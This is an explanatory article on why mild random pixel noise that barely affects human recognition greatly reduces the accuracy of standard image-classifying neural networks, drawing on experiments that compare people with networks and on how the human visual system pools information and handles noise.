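# Why mild image noise that people ignore can defeat neural networks

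## What is additive noise, and when does it count as mild?

Image noise is random variation in the brightness or colour of a picture's pixels. Cameras produce it in low light, where it looks like grain. People rarely have trouble naming what a moderately grainy photograph shows. But in experiments published between 2017 and 2021, noise that barely reduced people's accuracy could cut the accuracy of neural networks that classify photographs by half or more. Standard networks, meaning those trained on ordinary photographs with no noise deliberately added, were affected most.

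In April 2017, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran tested a commercial Google service that labels pictures (*Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, 2017). Its top label for a photograph of a teapot was "Teapot". When they set a random tenth of the picture's colour values to the darkest or brightest possible level, the top label became "Biology", although the teapot was still plainly visible behind the specks. With 100 photographs, they raised the share of altered values in steps of five percentage points until the service returned completely different labels, which took 14.25% on average and at most 35%. They judged by eye that the objects stayed recognisable, but did not measure human accuracy. Applying a simple noise filter to the noisy pictures first brought back most of the original labels, so the files still held the information that the service needed.

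### From pixels to a category

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each usually stored as three numbers from 0 to 255, one for each colour. Researchers often divide these numbers by 255 so that black is 0 and white is 1. An image classifier uses all the numbers to compute a score for each category, then picks the category with the highest score. Training adjusts the classifier's internal weights, often many millions of them, so that the right category scores higher on labelled pictures.

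A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, often three pixels by three, across the picture. Each grid produces a map of where a particular local pattern occurs. The next layer does the same to those maps, so units deeper in the network draw on larger regions of the picture. The last layer turns the result into category scores. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and repeatedly combines the lists through an operation called attention. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) notes that attention mixes all positions at once. Both designs start from the raw pixel values, so noise enters at the first step of the computation.

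Most of the networks in the early noise experiments learned from ImageNet, a database of millions of labelled photographs. The commonly used version has 1,000 categories, with up to about 1,300 training pictures in each and a separate validation set for testing. The categories are so fine that over a hundred of them are dog breeds. For this reason, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues merged a subset into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, before comparing networks with people in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018).

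### Additive noise and its relatives

Additive noise means random values added to each pixel, independently of what the image shows. In symbols:

x′ = clip(x + e)

Here x is the original image, e is an array of random numbers the same size as x, and "clip" sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. If the noise added is +0.07, a pixel at 0.50 becomes 0.57, while a pixel at 0.98 becomes 1 because the sum, 1.05, is clipped.

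Clipping makes the noise depend slightly on the image, because a nearly white pixel can't get much brighter. To limit this, Geirhos and colleagues first reduced the contrast of their greyscale pictures to 30%, which puts every pixel between 0.35 and 0.65. Noise of up to 0.35 in either direction then causes no clipping. At their two strongest noise levels, 0.6 and 0.9, clipping affected 17.2% and 44.4% of pixels.

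Kinds of additive noise differ in how their random values are distributed and in whether the values at neighbouring pixels are related. Uniform noise draws each value with equal probability from a range −w to +w. Gaussian noise draws it from a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ (sigma), so small changes are common and large ones rare. In white noise, each pixel's value is drawn independently. In correlated noise, neighbouring pixels get similar values, so the result looks more cloudy than grainy.

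Some familiar kinds of noise are not strictly additive. Salt-and-pepper noise, also known as impulse noise, replaces a random share of the pixel values with black or white. This discards the original values of those pixels, whereas additive noise keeps them as part of a sum. Salt-and-pepper noise turned the teapot into "Biology", though Hosseini and colleagues report similar results with Gaussian noise. Shot noise comes from light arriving as discrete photons, and its strength depends on the pixel's brightness. Speckle noise, as *HOLE* (2025) defines it, multiplies each random value by the pixel's brightness, so black areas stay unchanged.

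### Spatial frequency

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. A pattern's spatial frequency is how finely its brightness varies across the image. Low frequencies represent broad shapes and gradual shading, while high frequencies represent details such as fur, grass and sharp edges. A Fourier transform computes how much of each frequency an image contains, and the result is called the image's spectrum.

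White noise has a flat spectrum, with equal power at every frequency, whereas photographs are strongest at low frequencies. The average strength of the waves in a photograph falls roughly as 1/f, where f is the frequency, so doubling the frequency halves the strength. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) showed this contrast by plotting the spectra of photographs and Gaussian noise side by side in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. As white noise gets stronger, it therefore swamps the finest detail first and the broad shapes last. Broad shapes span many pixels, and averaging over those pixels largely cancels the noise. The mean of a 16 by 16 block contains 256 independent draws, so its noise is only a sixteenth as strong as the noise in a single pixel.

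Correlated noise does not cancel like this, because neighbouring draws shift their pixels in the same direction. In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) made correlated noise by averaging the spectra of 800 object photographs, giving each wave in the average spectrum a random position, and adding the waves together. The resulting noise has nearly the same 1/f spectrum as the photographs, but no objects or strong edges.

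### Scales of strength

Studies have measured noise in incompatible units, and the numbers mislead anyone who compares them directly.

Uniform noise is usually measured by its width w and ranges from −w to +w. Its standard deviation is w/√3, so w = 0.1 gives 0.1/1.732 = 0.058, or about 15 of the 255 grey levels. Gaussian noise is measured directly by its standard deviation, σ.

Jang and colleagues used a signal-to-signal-plus-noise ratio, or SSNR, which runs from 0 (noise only) to 1 (image only). They blended each picture S with a pure noise picture N:

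T = r · S + (1 − r) · N

where r is the SSNR and T is the picture that people and networks saw. Lowering r therefore does two things at once: it strengthens the noise and fades the object. Their white noise had a standard deviation of 255/6, about 42 grey levels, before blending. They did not match the power of their white and correlated noise, so an SSNR of 0.4 does not mean the same physical strength in both.

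Lowering an image's contrast matters as much as adding noise, so dividing the noise's standard deviation by the remaining contrast makes the different scales roughly comparable. The table gives this ratio for white noise, ignoring clipping. Its Gaussian rows use noise levels from ImageNet-C, a benchmark of degraded photographs.

| Noise setting | Standard deviation (0–1 scale) | In grey levels | Image contrast kept | Noise divided by contrast |
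|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, w = 0.1 (Geirhos and colleagues) | 0.058 | 15 | 30% | 0.19 |
| Uniform, w = 0.35 (Geirhos and colleagues) | 0.202 | 52 | 30% | 0.67 |
| Gaussian, ImageNet-C severity 1 | 0.08 | 20 | 100% | 0.08 |
| Gaussian, ImageNet-C severity 3 | 0.18 | 46 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Gaussian, ImageNet-C severity 5 | 0.38 | 97 | 100% | 0.38 |
| SSNR 0.75 (Jang and colleagues) | 0.042 | 11 | 75% | 0.06 |
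| SSNR 0.5 (Jang and colleagues) | 0.083 | 21 | 50% | 0.17 |
| SSNR 0.25 (Jang and colleagues) | 0.125 | 32 | 25% | 0.50 |

Uniform noise with w = 0.1 seems weaker than the lowest ImageNet-C severity when measured in grey levels. But Geirhos and colleagues added it to faded pictures, and relative to those it is about as strong as severity 3. The comparison is rough because ImageNet-C uses colour photographs, while both laboratory studies tested people on greyscale ones.

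### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C as a shared test for researchers in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). A corruption is any change that degrades an image without changing what it shows. They chose 15: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, four kinds of blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital effects such as pixelation and compression. They applied each to the ImageNet validation images at five severities, which gives 75 degraded versions of the set. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) lists the five values of σ for Gaussian noise as 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so the Gaussian noise images also have a little compression damage.

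Hendrycks and Dietterich meant the benchmark only for testing, so they asked researchers not to train on its corruptions, though they allowed training on other distortions, such as uniform noise. To score a network on one corruption, they add up its error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. The result is given as a percentage, so a network that scores 80 has four fifths of AlexNet's error on that corruption. The average over all 15 corruptions is called the mean corruption error, and lower is better. A companion set, ImageNet-P, contains much subtler changes, including minute Gaussian noise, and is used to measure how often a network's answer changes between the clean picture and its noisy copies.

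Researchers still use the severity scale. *When Relations Break* (2026) applied impulse noise at severity 2 to pictures and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 became less accurate at answering questions about how the objects relate to each other.

### Mild for whom?

Neither severity numbers nor researchers' labels for noise levels measure how hard a picture is for a person to recognize. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) calls Gaussian noise mild at σ = 0.1, moderate at 0.3 and strong at 0.5, based on how degraded pictures looked in preliminary experiments. *SwordBench* (2026) left out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because corruption at that level often hides the object, yet for Gaussian noise severity 5 is only σ = 0.38. Picture size explains some of these disagreements. Two common sizes in this research are 224 by 224 pixels and 32 by 32, and the larger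 has 49 times as many pixels to average the noise over at the same σ.

Human performance is the better yardstick, and by that measure noise is mild when human accuracy barely falls below its level on clean images. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a scale. It uses existing data on people classifying distorted photographs and converts each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 100%. A distortion's score is the mean logit on distorted images minus the mean logit on clean ones, divided by the standard deviation for clean ones. Suppose people score 95% on clean pictures and 90% with noise, and the standard deviation is 0.5. The logits are 2.94 and 2.20, and the score is about −1.5. A fall from 55% to 50% would give only −0.4, so the scale is more sensitive at high accuracy, where mild noise has its effect.

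Of the 65 distortion conditions they examined, including noise, blur and contrast loss, only seven had no significant effect on people's accuracy. People still did better than chance in 54 of the conditions. Strictly mild distortion is therefore a small part of what laboratories have tested, and much of the published data concerns images that people also find harder, though less so than networks do. With four participants per condition, a significance test could easily miss a small drop in accuracy, so even the seven conditions may still have made images slightly harder for people to recognize.

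*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) sets out an engineering requirement for vision components, which should keep giving correct answers when an image changes by no more than people can tolerate. It estimates this "human-tolerated range" for each kind of change from experiments in which 2,000 participants tried to recognise cars in images altered by eight transformations, including Gaussian noise.

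Pixel distance is a simpler measure of the difference between two images, but it doesn't show whether people would notice the change. To calculate it, you square the change in every pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root. For Gaussian noise the result is typically σ√n, where n is the number of values (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*). A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.08 moves it a distance of about 31. Brightening the whole picture by 0.08 moves it just as far, and few people would notice. Turning a white patch of 18 by 18 pixels black also moves it about 31, but could remove a bird's head. Pixel distance is also a poor guide to how noise affects networks. Yin and colleagues held the distance fixed, moved the noise from one spatial frequency to another,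 and found very different error rates.

One compromise is to use a computed measure of visual similarity. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) found, for every corruption in ImageNet-C, the level of Gaussian noise that changes the pictures by the same amount by this kind of measure. This allows fog and blur to be compared with noise on one scale, but the measure is a substitute for human judgement and needs to be checked against it.

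### Random noise and designed perturbations

Much of the research on fragile classifiers concerns adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly after a search for a change that makes a particular network fail. Adding random noise requires no search and no knowledge of the network, and the same noisy image can be shown to any number of networks and people.

Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to random corruption as the probability of a correct answer, averaged over the corruptions that occur. For designed perturbations, they use the probability of a correct answer under the worst change δ whose size stays below some small limit. A network can do well on average and very badly in the worst case. The teapot experiment has some features of a designed perturbation, since Hosseini and colleagues kept raising the amount of noise until the service failed and described this as an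 attack. However, they searched only over the amount of noise and left its pattern to chance.

Designed perturbations can also be much smaller than random noise. For one ImageNet classifier and a photograph of a panda, Ford and colleagues found a designed perturbation that changed the classifier's answer while moving the image less than a hundredth as far, in pixel distance, as typical Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08.

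## How far did networks fall behind people on noisy images?

The simplest way to measure the gap is to give people and networks the same noisy pictures and the same list of possible answers. Dodge and Karam (2017) did this in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, using photographs of ten dog breeds that look alike, which made the test hard. They added Gaussian noise at five strengths, with standard deviations from 40 to 200 grey levels. They went that high because people in a preliminary test still did well at 100. On the ImageNet-C scale, the weakest noise falls just short of severity 3 and the strongest is about twice as strong as severity 5.

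Fifteen people took the test through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They could look at each picture for as long as they liked and compare it with example photographs of each breed. Each picture appeared first at its noisiest, and a less noisy version came up later in the test if the person answered wrongly. Dodge and Karam skipped the cleaner versions after a right answer, assuming the person would recognise those too. They scored the networks by the same procedure.

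The networks were VGG16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50, three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Dodge and Karam gave each one a new final layer for the ten breeds and trained that layer on 250 clean photographs. On clean pictures people averaged 92.9% accuracy, and the networks did about as well or better. On noisy pictures people did much better than all three. Dodge and Karam also fine-tuned the networks (continued their training) on noisy copies of the photographs, which narrowed the gap but left it wide. With only 250 photographs, however, this was a weak test of what noise training can do. Noise also hurt the networks more than blur did, whereas people had more trouble with blur.

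### Accuracy in white noise

Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, controlled the viewing conditions more tightly. Five people sat in a dark room with their chins on a rest. In each trial they looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds and then saw a picture for 200 milliseconds. A patch of strong correlated noise, called a mask, replaced the picture for another 200 milliseconds. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 everyday categories. Random guessing would score 6.25%. The pictures were greyscale, at 30% contrast, with uniform white noise of width w. Each person judged 1,280 different pictures, 160 at each of eight noise levels.

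Three convolutional networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, were given the same test. The table shows the accuracies without noise and at w = 0.1, which is roughly severity 3 on the ImageNet-C scale.

| Observer | Accuracy at w = 0 | Accuracy at w = 0.1 | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of five) | 80.5% | 75.1% | 5.4 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 45.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 47.7 |
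| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 50.7 |

Without noise, VGG-16 beat people by nine points and GoogLeNet by one, which put the average person third out of four. At a noise level of w = 0.1, people led VGG-16 by 31 points and GoogLeNet by 41.

The gap can also be measured by how much noise it takes to bring each observer down to the same accuracy. People fell to about 46% at w = 0.35. Geirhos and colleagues brought the networks to within five points of that with noise of only w = 0.10 for VGG-16, 0.08 for GoogLeNet and 0.06 for AlexNet. People therefore tolerated between three and a half and six times as much noise as the networks. At w = 0.35, all three networks performed at chance, and AlexNet and GoogLeNet classified almost every picture as a bottle.

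In the 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues replaced AlexNet and VGG-16 with the deeper ResNet-152 and VGG-19, and compared people with networks on twelve kinds of distortion. People and networks did about equally well on greyscale images and images with altered colours. People did slightly better at low contrast and much better with uniform noise, blur and rotation. The human noise results came from the five people in the earlier experiment, so the study did not independently check human accuracy. It did show that a network with 152 layers had the same weakness. In their review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) put people at around 50 to 60% correct at a noise level where all the networks of 2018 were essentially guessing.

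### White noise against correlated noise

These experiments used only white noise. Jang and colleagues compared the effects of white and correlated noise on 20 people and eight standard networks, ranging from AlexNet to ResNet-152. They used 800 greyscale photographs in 16 categories from ImageNet's validation set, so neither the people nor the networks had seen the images before.

Each person did one session with white noise and one with correlated noise, and half of them started with each kind. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose a category. The SSNR, which is the picture's share of the mix of picture and noise, was set to one of ten levels. Jang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each observer's accuracy and took the SSNR where it crossed 50% as the recognition threshold. A lower threshold is better because it means the observer can recognise pictures through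 more noise.

| Observer | Threshold in white noise | Threshold in correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| People (average of 20) | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Standard networks (average of eight) | 0.535 | 0.446 |

People did better than the networks in both kinds of noise. White noise was the easier kind for people but the harder kind for seven of the eight networks. In white noise, most of them lost accuracy steeply as the SSNR fell from 0.6 to 0.4, while people lost far less.

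Jang and colleagues had not expected this. Averaging over neighbouring pixels cancels white noise but not correlated noise, and a convolutional network can do this averaging. A network that pooled information well over large areas should therefore have handled white noise better than correlated noise, as people did.

Thresholds understate the size of the difference, because lowering the SSNR also fades the object. At an SSNR of r, each unit of picture comes with (1 − r)/r units of noise. For white noise this gives:

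people: 0.745 / 0.255 = 2.92

networks: 0.465 / 0.535 = 0.87

People could take about 3.4 times as much white noise as networks, relative to the picture, before falling to 50%. This is close to the factor of 3.5 for VGG-16 in the 2017 experiment, although that experiment used different people, different pictures and a differently shaped noise distribution. For correlated noise, the same calculation gives 2.17 for people and 1.24 for networks, a factor of only 1.75.

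The reversal depends partly on how strong each kind of noise was. Jang and colleagues did not match the power of the two kinds, so their thresholds can't show that either is harder in itself. Stronger correlated noise would have raised the thresholds for that noise by the same factor in people and networks. By the figures above, people and networks would have agreed on which kind was harder only if the correlated noise had been at least a quarter weaker or over 40% stronger. Even then, because both thresholds would have changed by the same factor, people's advantage would have been about twice as large in white noise as in correlated noise.

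The gap also depends on what is being recognised. In *Investigating the impact of Gaussian noise on face recognition performance*, Jeon, Parde and Tong (2024) showed people 80 photographs of each of ten celebrities in Gaussian noise, each for 200 milliseconds. They gave the same pictures to a version of AlexNet trained to recognise faces. The thresholds for faces were 0.17 for people and 0.25 for the network, compared with 0.26 and 0.5 for objects in the earlier work. Measured by the ratio of noise to picture, people's advantage shrinks from a factor of about 2.8 for objects to 1.6 for faces.

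Jeon and colleagues chose faces because recognising them depends more on low spatial frequencies, which white noise damages least, than recognising objects does. The result fits that idea, but it comes from a single network, and telling ten celebrities apart also differs in other ways from sorting objects into 16 categories.

### Was the comparison fair?

People and networks can't take exactly the same test, and every choice in the design favours one side or the other. Brief exposure puts people at a disadvantage, because in everyday life they look for longer than 200 milliseconds and move their eyes. Geirhos and colleagues kept the exposure short because their networks process a picture in a single pass from input to output, whereas the brain also sends signals from later stages of vision back to earlier ones. A short view followed by a mask leaves little time for that feedback. *The Comparison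 of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) gives the same reason for its own 200-millisecond condition, and notes that this condition does not measure people's best performance.

The gap also appears at other exposure times. Dodge and Karam's online participants had unlimited time and spent a median of six seconds on each clean picture in a warm-up round. In a follow-up, *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, the pair cut the exposure to 100 milliseconds, too short for any eye movement. Eight people came to the laboratory and sorted pictures of easily distinguished kinds, such as elephants, flamingos and butterflies. They scored 99.3% on clean pictures, nearly the same as the networks, and again did far better than standard networks on noisy ones.

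Converting ImageNet's 1,000 categories into 16 everyday ones could put the networks at a disadvantage. In 2017, Geirhos and colleagues considered only the ImageNet categories that belonged to one of the 16, and took the network's answer to be the everyday category containing the highest-scoring one. If twenty dog breeds scored 3% each and one kind of clock scored 5%, the answer would be "clock", even though the dog breeds totalled 60%. In 2018, they added up the scores within each everyday category, which would give "dog" in this example, and networks still did far worse than people on noisy images. The problem does not arise in the experiment by Jang and colleagues, because each of their 16 categories, such as teapot or tabby cat, was a single ImageNet category.

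Only five people took the noise test, and one of them was an author of the study. However, each human accuracy is based on 800 judgements. If those were independent, chance would typically shift a score of 75% by about 1.5 points, far less than the 31-point gap between people and VGG-16. The human loss of 5.4 points is less certain, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from one to nine points. "Barely affected" is therefore a fair description of the five people at w = 0.1, but the experiment doesn't show precisely how much such noise lowers people's accuracy in general. Jang and colleagues tested 20 people, which makes it very unlikely that the gap came from an unusual handful of observers.

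Fading the pictures to 30% contrast may also have hurt the networks, which had learned mostly from photographs at full contrast. In a separate experiment without noise, people, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet scored between 91 and 94% on greyscale pictures at full contrast, and AlexNet scored 84%. People and all three networks scored lower at w = 0 in the noise test. But those pictures had the same reduced contrast as the noisy ones, so the losses in the table are in addition to any caused by fading alone. Fading may still have made the networks more vulnerable to noise, but Dodge and Karam's experiments found the gap without fading the pictures first.

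Several smaller details of the 2017 experiment favoured the networks. The pictures came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had already learned from clean versions of them. People saw the noise levels in random order, which usually gives lower accuracy than seeing many pictures in a row at the same level. Failing to click in time counted as an error, though this happened in only about 1% of trials.

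Other details favoured people. They had about ten minutes of practice, with the right answer shown after each mistake, and they saw the full 256 by 256 pixel image, while the networks received only the central 224 by 224 pixels. People also viewed the screen from 123 centimetres away, which made each pixel about 0.7 minutes of arc wide. Standard eyesight tests count one minute of arc as normal resolution, so the eye probably blurred some of the finest noise before it reached the brain. This blurring can't be the whole explanation, since Dodge and Karam's online participants sat at whatever distance they liked.

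The size of the gap also depends on which networks are tested. Wichmann and Geirhos advise vision scientists to stop using AlexNet as their default, because newer networks are better models of human vision by most measures. AlexNet was the weakest network in the 2017 test and the only one in the face experiment. VGG-16 and ResNet-152 also fell behind people in object recognition, so leaving AlexNet out would not remove that gap. These object-recognition networks were all trained on ImageNet, and some later models trained on far more pictures came much closer to people. But Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) observe in *Better Models Through Worse Images* that convolutional networks still often fail on degraded pictures.

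### Do people have an unfair head start?

Dodge and Karam objected that people had an unfair advantage, because they may have seen noisy and blurred scenes all their lives, while the networks Geirhos and colleagues tested had never trained on noise. When Dodge and Karam fine-tuned networks on noisy pictures for their 100-millisecond experiment, the networks came close to people at most noise levels, though people stayed ahead at the strongest. They point out that their categories were so easy that colour alone might have given away some of the answers.

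Unequal experience is a serious problem if the aim is to compare the designs of brains and networks, because it could produce the gap even if both were equally capable of learning to handle noise. It matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on a standard network in poor light, who mainly needs to know how it performs.

Geirhos and colleagues consider a similar objection in their 2017 paper and reply that people also cope with distortions they are very unlikely to have seen before. They tested "eidolons", computer-distorted pictures meant to resemble how things look out of the corner of the eye. At the distortion level with the largest gap, people scored 75.3% and the three networks averaged 38.3%. This shows that people don't need practice with a particular distortion to do well on it, though they might still handle white noise less well without a lifetime of seeing things in rain,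 at dusk and through dirty windows.

Children are a more direct test because they have had less time to gather experience. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) tested 146 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15, 48 of them on salt-and-pepper noise that replaced 10, 20 or 35% of the pixels. They turned the task into a game and showed each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask. Children aged four to six already did better on distorted pictures than networks trained on ImageNet. Huber and colleagues also estimated how many images the children had seen in their lives, and concluded that human robustness requires relatively little data. The choice of photographs favoured people, because the researchers used only those that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, to avoid frustrating the children.

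Practice does help adults, however. Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, trained 20 people on 800 noisy pictures over four sessions. Afterwards they could recognise new pictures at a lower SSNR. In a second experiment, people improved only on the category they had practised, which was either animals or objects such as vehicles and furniture. They had apparently learned how particular things look in noise rather than how to ignore noise in general.

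Before this training, people had much lower thresholds than the six standard networks in the same study. Jang and Tong suspect that this came from everyday encounters with rain, snow and dust. The results from children don't rule that out, because even a four-year-old has spent years seeing in bad light and bad weather. But the results do make it unlikely that people need decades of such experience to outperform a standard network.

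## Why does pixel noise trouble people so little?

To recognise a dog, a person relies on patterns that cover many pixels, and random noise largely cancels over an area that large. Suppose each of n pixels carries independent noise with standard deviation σ. The variances of independent values add up, so the sum of the n noise values has variance nσ² and standard deviation σ√n. The average is the sum divided by n, so its standard deviation is:

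σ√n / n = σ/√n

Uniform noise of width 0.1 lowered people's accuracy by about 5 percentage points and VGG-16's by about 46. Its standard deviation is 0.058. Averaging the 64 pixels in an 8 by 8 block divides that by √64, or 8, which leaves about 0.007, less than two of the 255 grey levels.

Suppose a dog with a brightness of 0.47 stands in front of a wall with a brightness of 0.52. With this noise, a single pixel of the dog comes out brighter than a single pixel of the wall about 28% of the time. If we average an 8 by 8 block of pixels from each, the dog's average comes out brighter less than one time in a million. Averaging blurs away whiskers and fur, but it preserves the dog's outline, which may be a hundred pixels across. Averaging reduces correlated noise much less.

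The structure of the visual system allows this kind of pooling. Each neuron responds to light from a limited region, called its receptive field, and receptive fields are larger at later stages. Some of the averaging happens earlier, in the eye.

### What the eye filters out

Vision scientists measure spatial frequency in cycles per degree, the number of light and dark stripe pairs that fit into one degree of the visual field. A degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length. For each frequency, researchers find the faintest contrast at which a person can detect the stripes. The person's contrast sensitivity is one divided by that contrast. It usually peaks between 2 and 6 cycles per degree and falls off on both sides, according to *Noise Provides New Insights on Contrast Sensitivity Function* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2014). *The Pattern of Retinal Ganglion Cell Loss in OPA1-Related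 Autosomal Dominant Optic Atrophy* explains that blur from the eye's optics and the size of the receptive fields jointly limit the response to the finest detail.

In the 2017 laboratory experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, each pixel was about 0.7 minutes of arc wide, so one degree spanned 86 pixels. The finest stripes the screen could show, one pixel light and one pixel dark, had 43 cycles per degree, but normal eyesight resolves about 30. White noise has equal power at every frequency, so roughly 60% of its power was above 30 cycles per degree and only about 3% was at 8 or below. The eye's blur could therefore remove much of the noise but little of the picture, which is strongest at low frequencies.

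Moving closer to the screen weakens this protection. Pelli and Farell (1999) point out in *Why use noise?* that the power of white noise at each visible frequency is proportional to the area that one noise grain covers in the visual field. Halving the viewing distance quadruples that area, and therefore the noise power. Sensitivity also depends on other conditions, such as screen brightness and pattern size. Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) combined measurements from 18 studies in *castleCSF* to model these effects. The amount of noise the eye removes therefore varies across screens and viewers, and no single figure holds for all of them.

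### Gain control

Neurons in the visual system also adjust to the overall level of activity around them. In divisive normalisation, a neuron's response is its input divided by a factor that reflects the activity of a pool of nearby neurons. In a simple form:

response = input / (s + average input of the pool)

where s is a constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose s is 1, a neuron at the edge of an object has an input of 10, and the pool averages 4. The neuron's response is 10/5 = 2, and a typical neighbour's is 4/5 = 0.8. If noise adds 3 to every input, the responses become 13/8 = 1.63 and 7/8 = 0.88. Without the division they would have risen from 10 to 13 and from 4 to 7.

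Later stages of vision therefore get signals in roughly their usual range. However, the division can't restore the ratio between the two neurons' responses, which still falls from 2.5 to 1.86. Gain control may help the brain read a noisy signal, but reducing the noise still requires pooling.

The evidence that brains normalise is good. *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex during object-based attention* traces the idea to recordings from the cat's primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, and cites later evidence from monkeys and people. In *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, a model with normalisation was better than simpler models at predicting how macaque neurons respond to natural images. Wichmann and Geirhos list spatial filters and divisive gain control among the standard building blocks of models of human spatial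 vision.

The evidence that normalisation protects against noise comes mainly from artificial networks. Yin, Schaafsma and colleagues (2019), in *LocalNorm*, built networks that adapt to the brightness and contrast of each part of a picture, and improved accuracy on noisy images by up to three times. Cirincione and colleagues, in *Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions*, added normalisation to a network whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex. It kept 99% of its accuracy on clean images and became 18% more robust in relative terms. That improvement is for common corruptions in general, so it doesn't show how much normalisation helped with noise. Neither experiment measures how much gain control contributes to robustness in people.

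### Noise inside the visual system

Human vision is noisy even when the picture is clean, because light arrives as random photons and neurons respond somewhat differently each time. Psychologists add noise to displays partly to measure this internal noise. Pelli and Farell describe the method in terms of contrast energy, which is the square of a pattern's contrast summed over its area. When an experimenter adds white noise of power density N, the energy E that a person needs to reach a fixed accuracy follows a straight line:

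E = D · (N + Neq)

Here D is the ratio of signal to noise that the person needs, and Neq is the equivalent noise, the amount of noise on the screen that would do as much harm as the noise inside the person. Two measurements are enough to find both. Suppose a person needs an energy of 1 on a blank background and 5 in noise with N = 8. Then D is (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5, and Neq is 1/0.5 = 2.

The equation helps explain why mild noise troubles people so little. If the noise on the screen is much weaker than the observer's internal noise, it hardly changes the total. When the two are equal, the required energy doubles, but the required contrast rises by only 41%, because energy is proportional to the square of contrast. Raising the required contrast tenfold takes noise with 99 times the power of the internal noise. An object that stands out clearly in a clean photograph has more contrast than it needs,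 so accuracy doesn't fall much until the noise raises the required contrast close to the object's own.

Chen and colleagues measured how the effect of noise varies with spatial frequency. Four adults each completed 18,000 trials of detecting stripes in noise, with coarser noise grains for coarser stripes. For one of them, the faintest detectable contrast at 8 cycles per degree was about 13%, both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.08. The strongest noise, 0.32, raised it to 24%. At 0.5 cycles per degree, the same noise raised the faintest detectable contrast from 0.7% to 21%, a factor of nearly 30.

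Chen and colleagues fitted a model to these results and found that internal noise rises steeply as stripes get finer, while the gain on the signal changes much less. They therefore argue against treating the contrast sensitivity curve as a filter at the front of the visual system. Such a filter would weaken fine noise before the brain processed it, whereas internal noise makes weak external noise unimportant by comparison. But their stripes were no finer than 8 cycles per degree, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the eye's optics filter much finer pixel noise.

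### Robust but wasteful

People could be good at seeing through noise because they use nearly all the information in a picture. Vision scientists can test this by comparing people with an ideal observer, a mathematical decision-maker that uses all the available information to make as few errors as possible. Efficiency is the energy the ideal observer needs divided by the energy a person needs for the same accuracy. To discount internal noise, Pelli and Farell first subtract the energy the person needs on a blank background from the energy the person needs in noise.

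People identify letters with a reported efficiency of close to 10%, so they need about ten times the energy that the ideal observer needs, or √10 = 3.2 times the contrast. Efficiency was the same for exposures from 60 milliseconds to 4 seconds. If that also holds for objects, the 200-millisecond exposures in the comparisons with networks reduced people's performance only slightly in strong noise.

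In *Human Efficiency for Recognizing 3-D Objects in Luminance Noise*, Tjan, Braje and colleagues (1995) measured the efficiency of object recognition using computer images of a wedge, a cone, a cylinder and a pyramid, each from eight viewpoints. Two of the researchers served as the observers. They studied all 32 images beforehand, then viewed each image in Gaussian noise for one second and had to name the object. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of nearly half the screen's average brightness.

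The ideal observer for this task stores all 32 clean images. Given a noisy image R, it calculates a score for each object i:

score(i) = Σⱼ exp(−‖R − Tᵢⱼ‖² / 2σ²) · P(Tᵢⱼ)

Tᵢⱼ is the stored image of object i from viewpoint j, and ‖R − Tᵢⱼ‖ is its pixel distance from the noisy image R. P(Tᵢⱼ) is the probability that the experimenter shows that image, here 1/32 for each. The exponential turns a small distance into a high likelihood, and the sum combines the eight viewpoints. The answer is the object with the highest score.

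| How the objects were drawn | Average human efficiency | Contrast needed, relative to the ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| Small silhouettes | 7.8% | about 3.6 times |
| Large silhouettes | 4.5% | about 4.7 times |
| Shaded objects | 3.3% | about 5.5 times |
| Line drawings | 2.7% | about 6.1 times |

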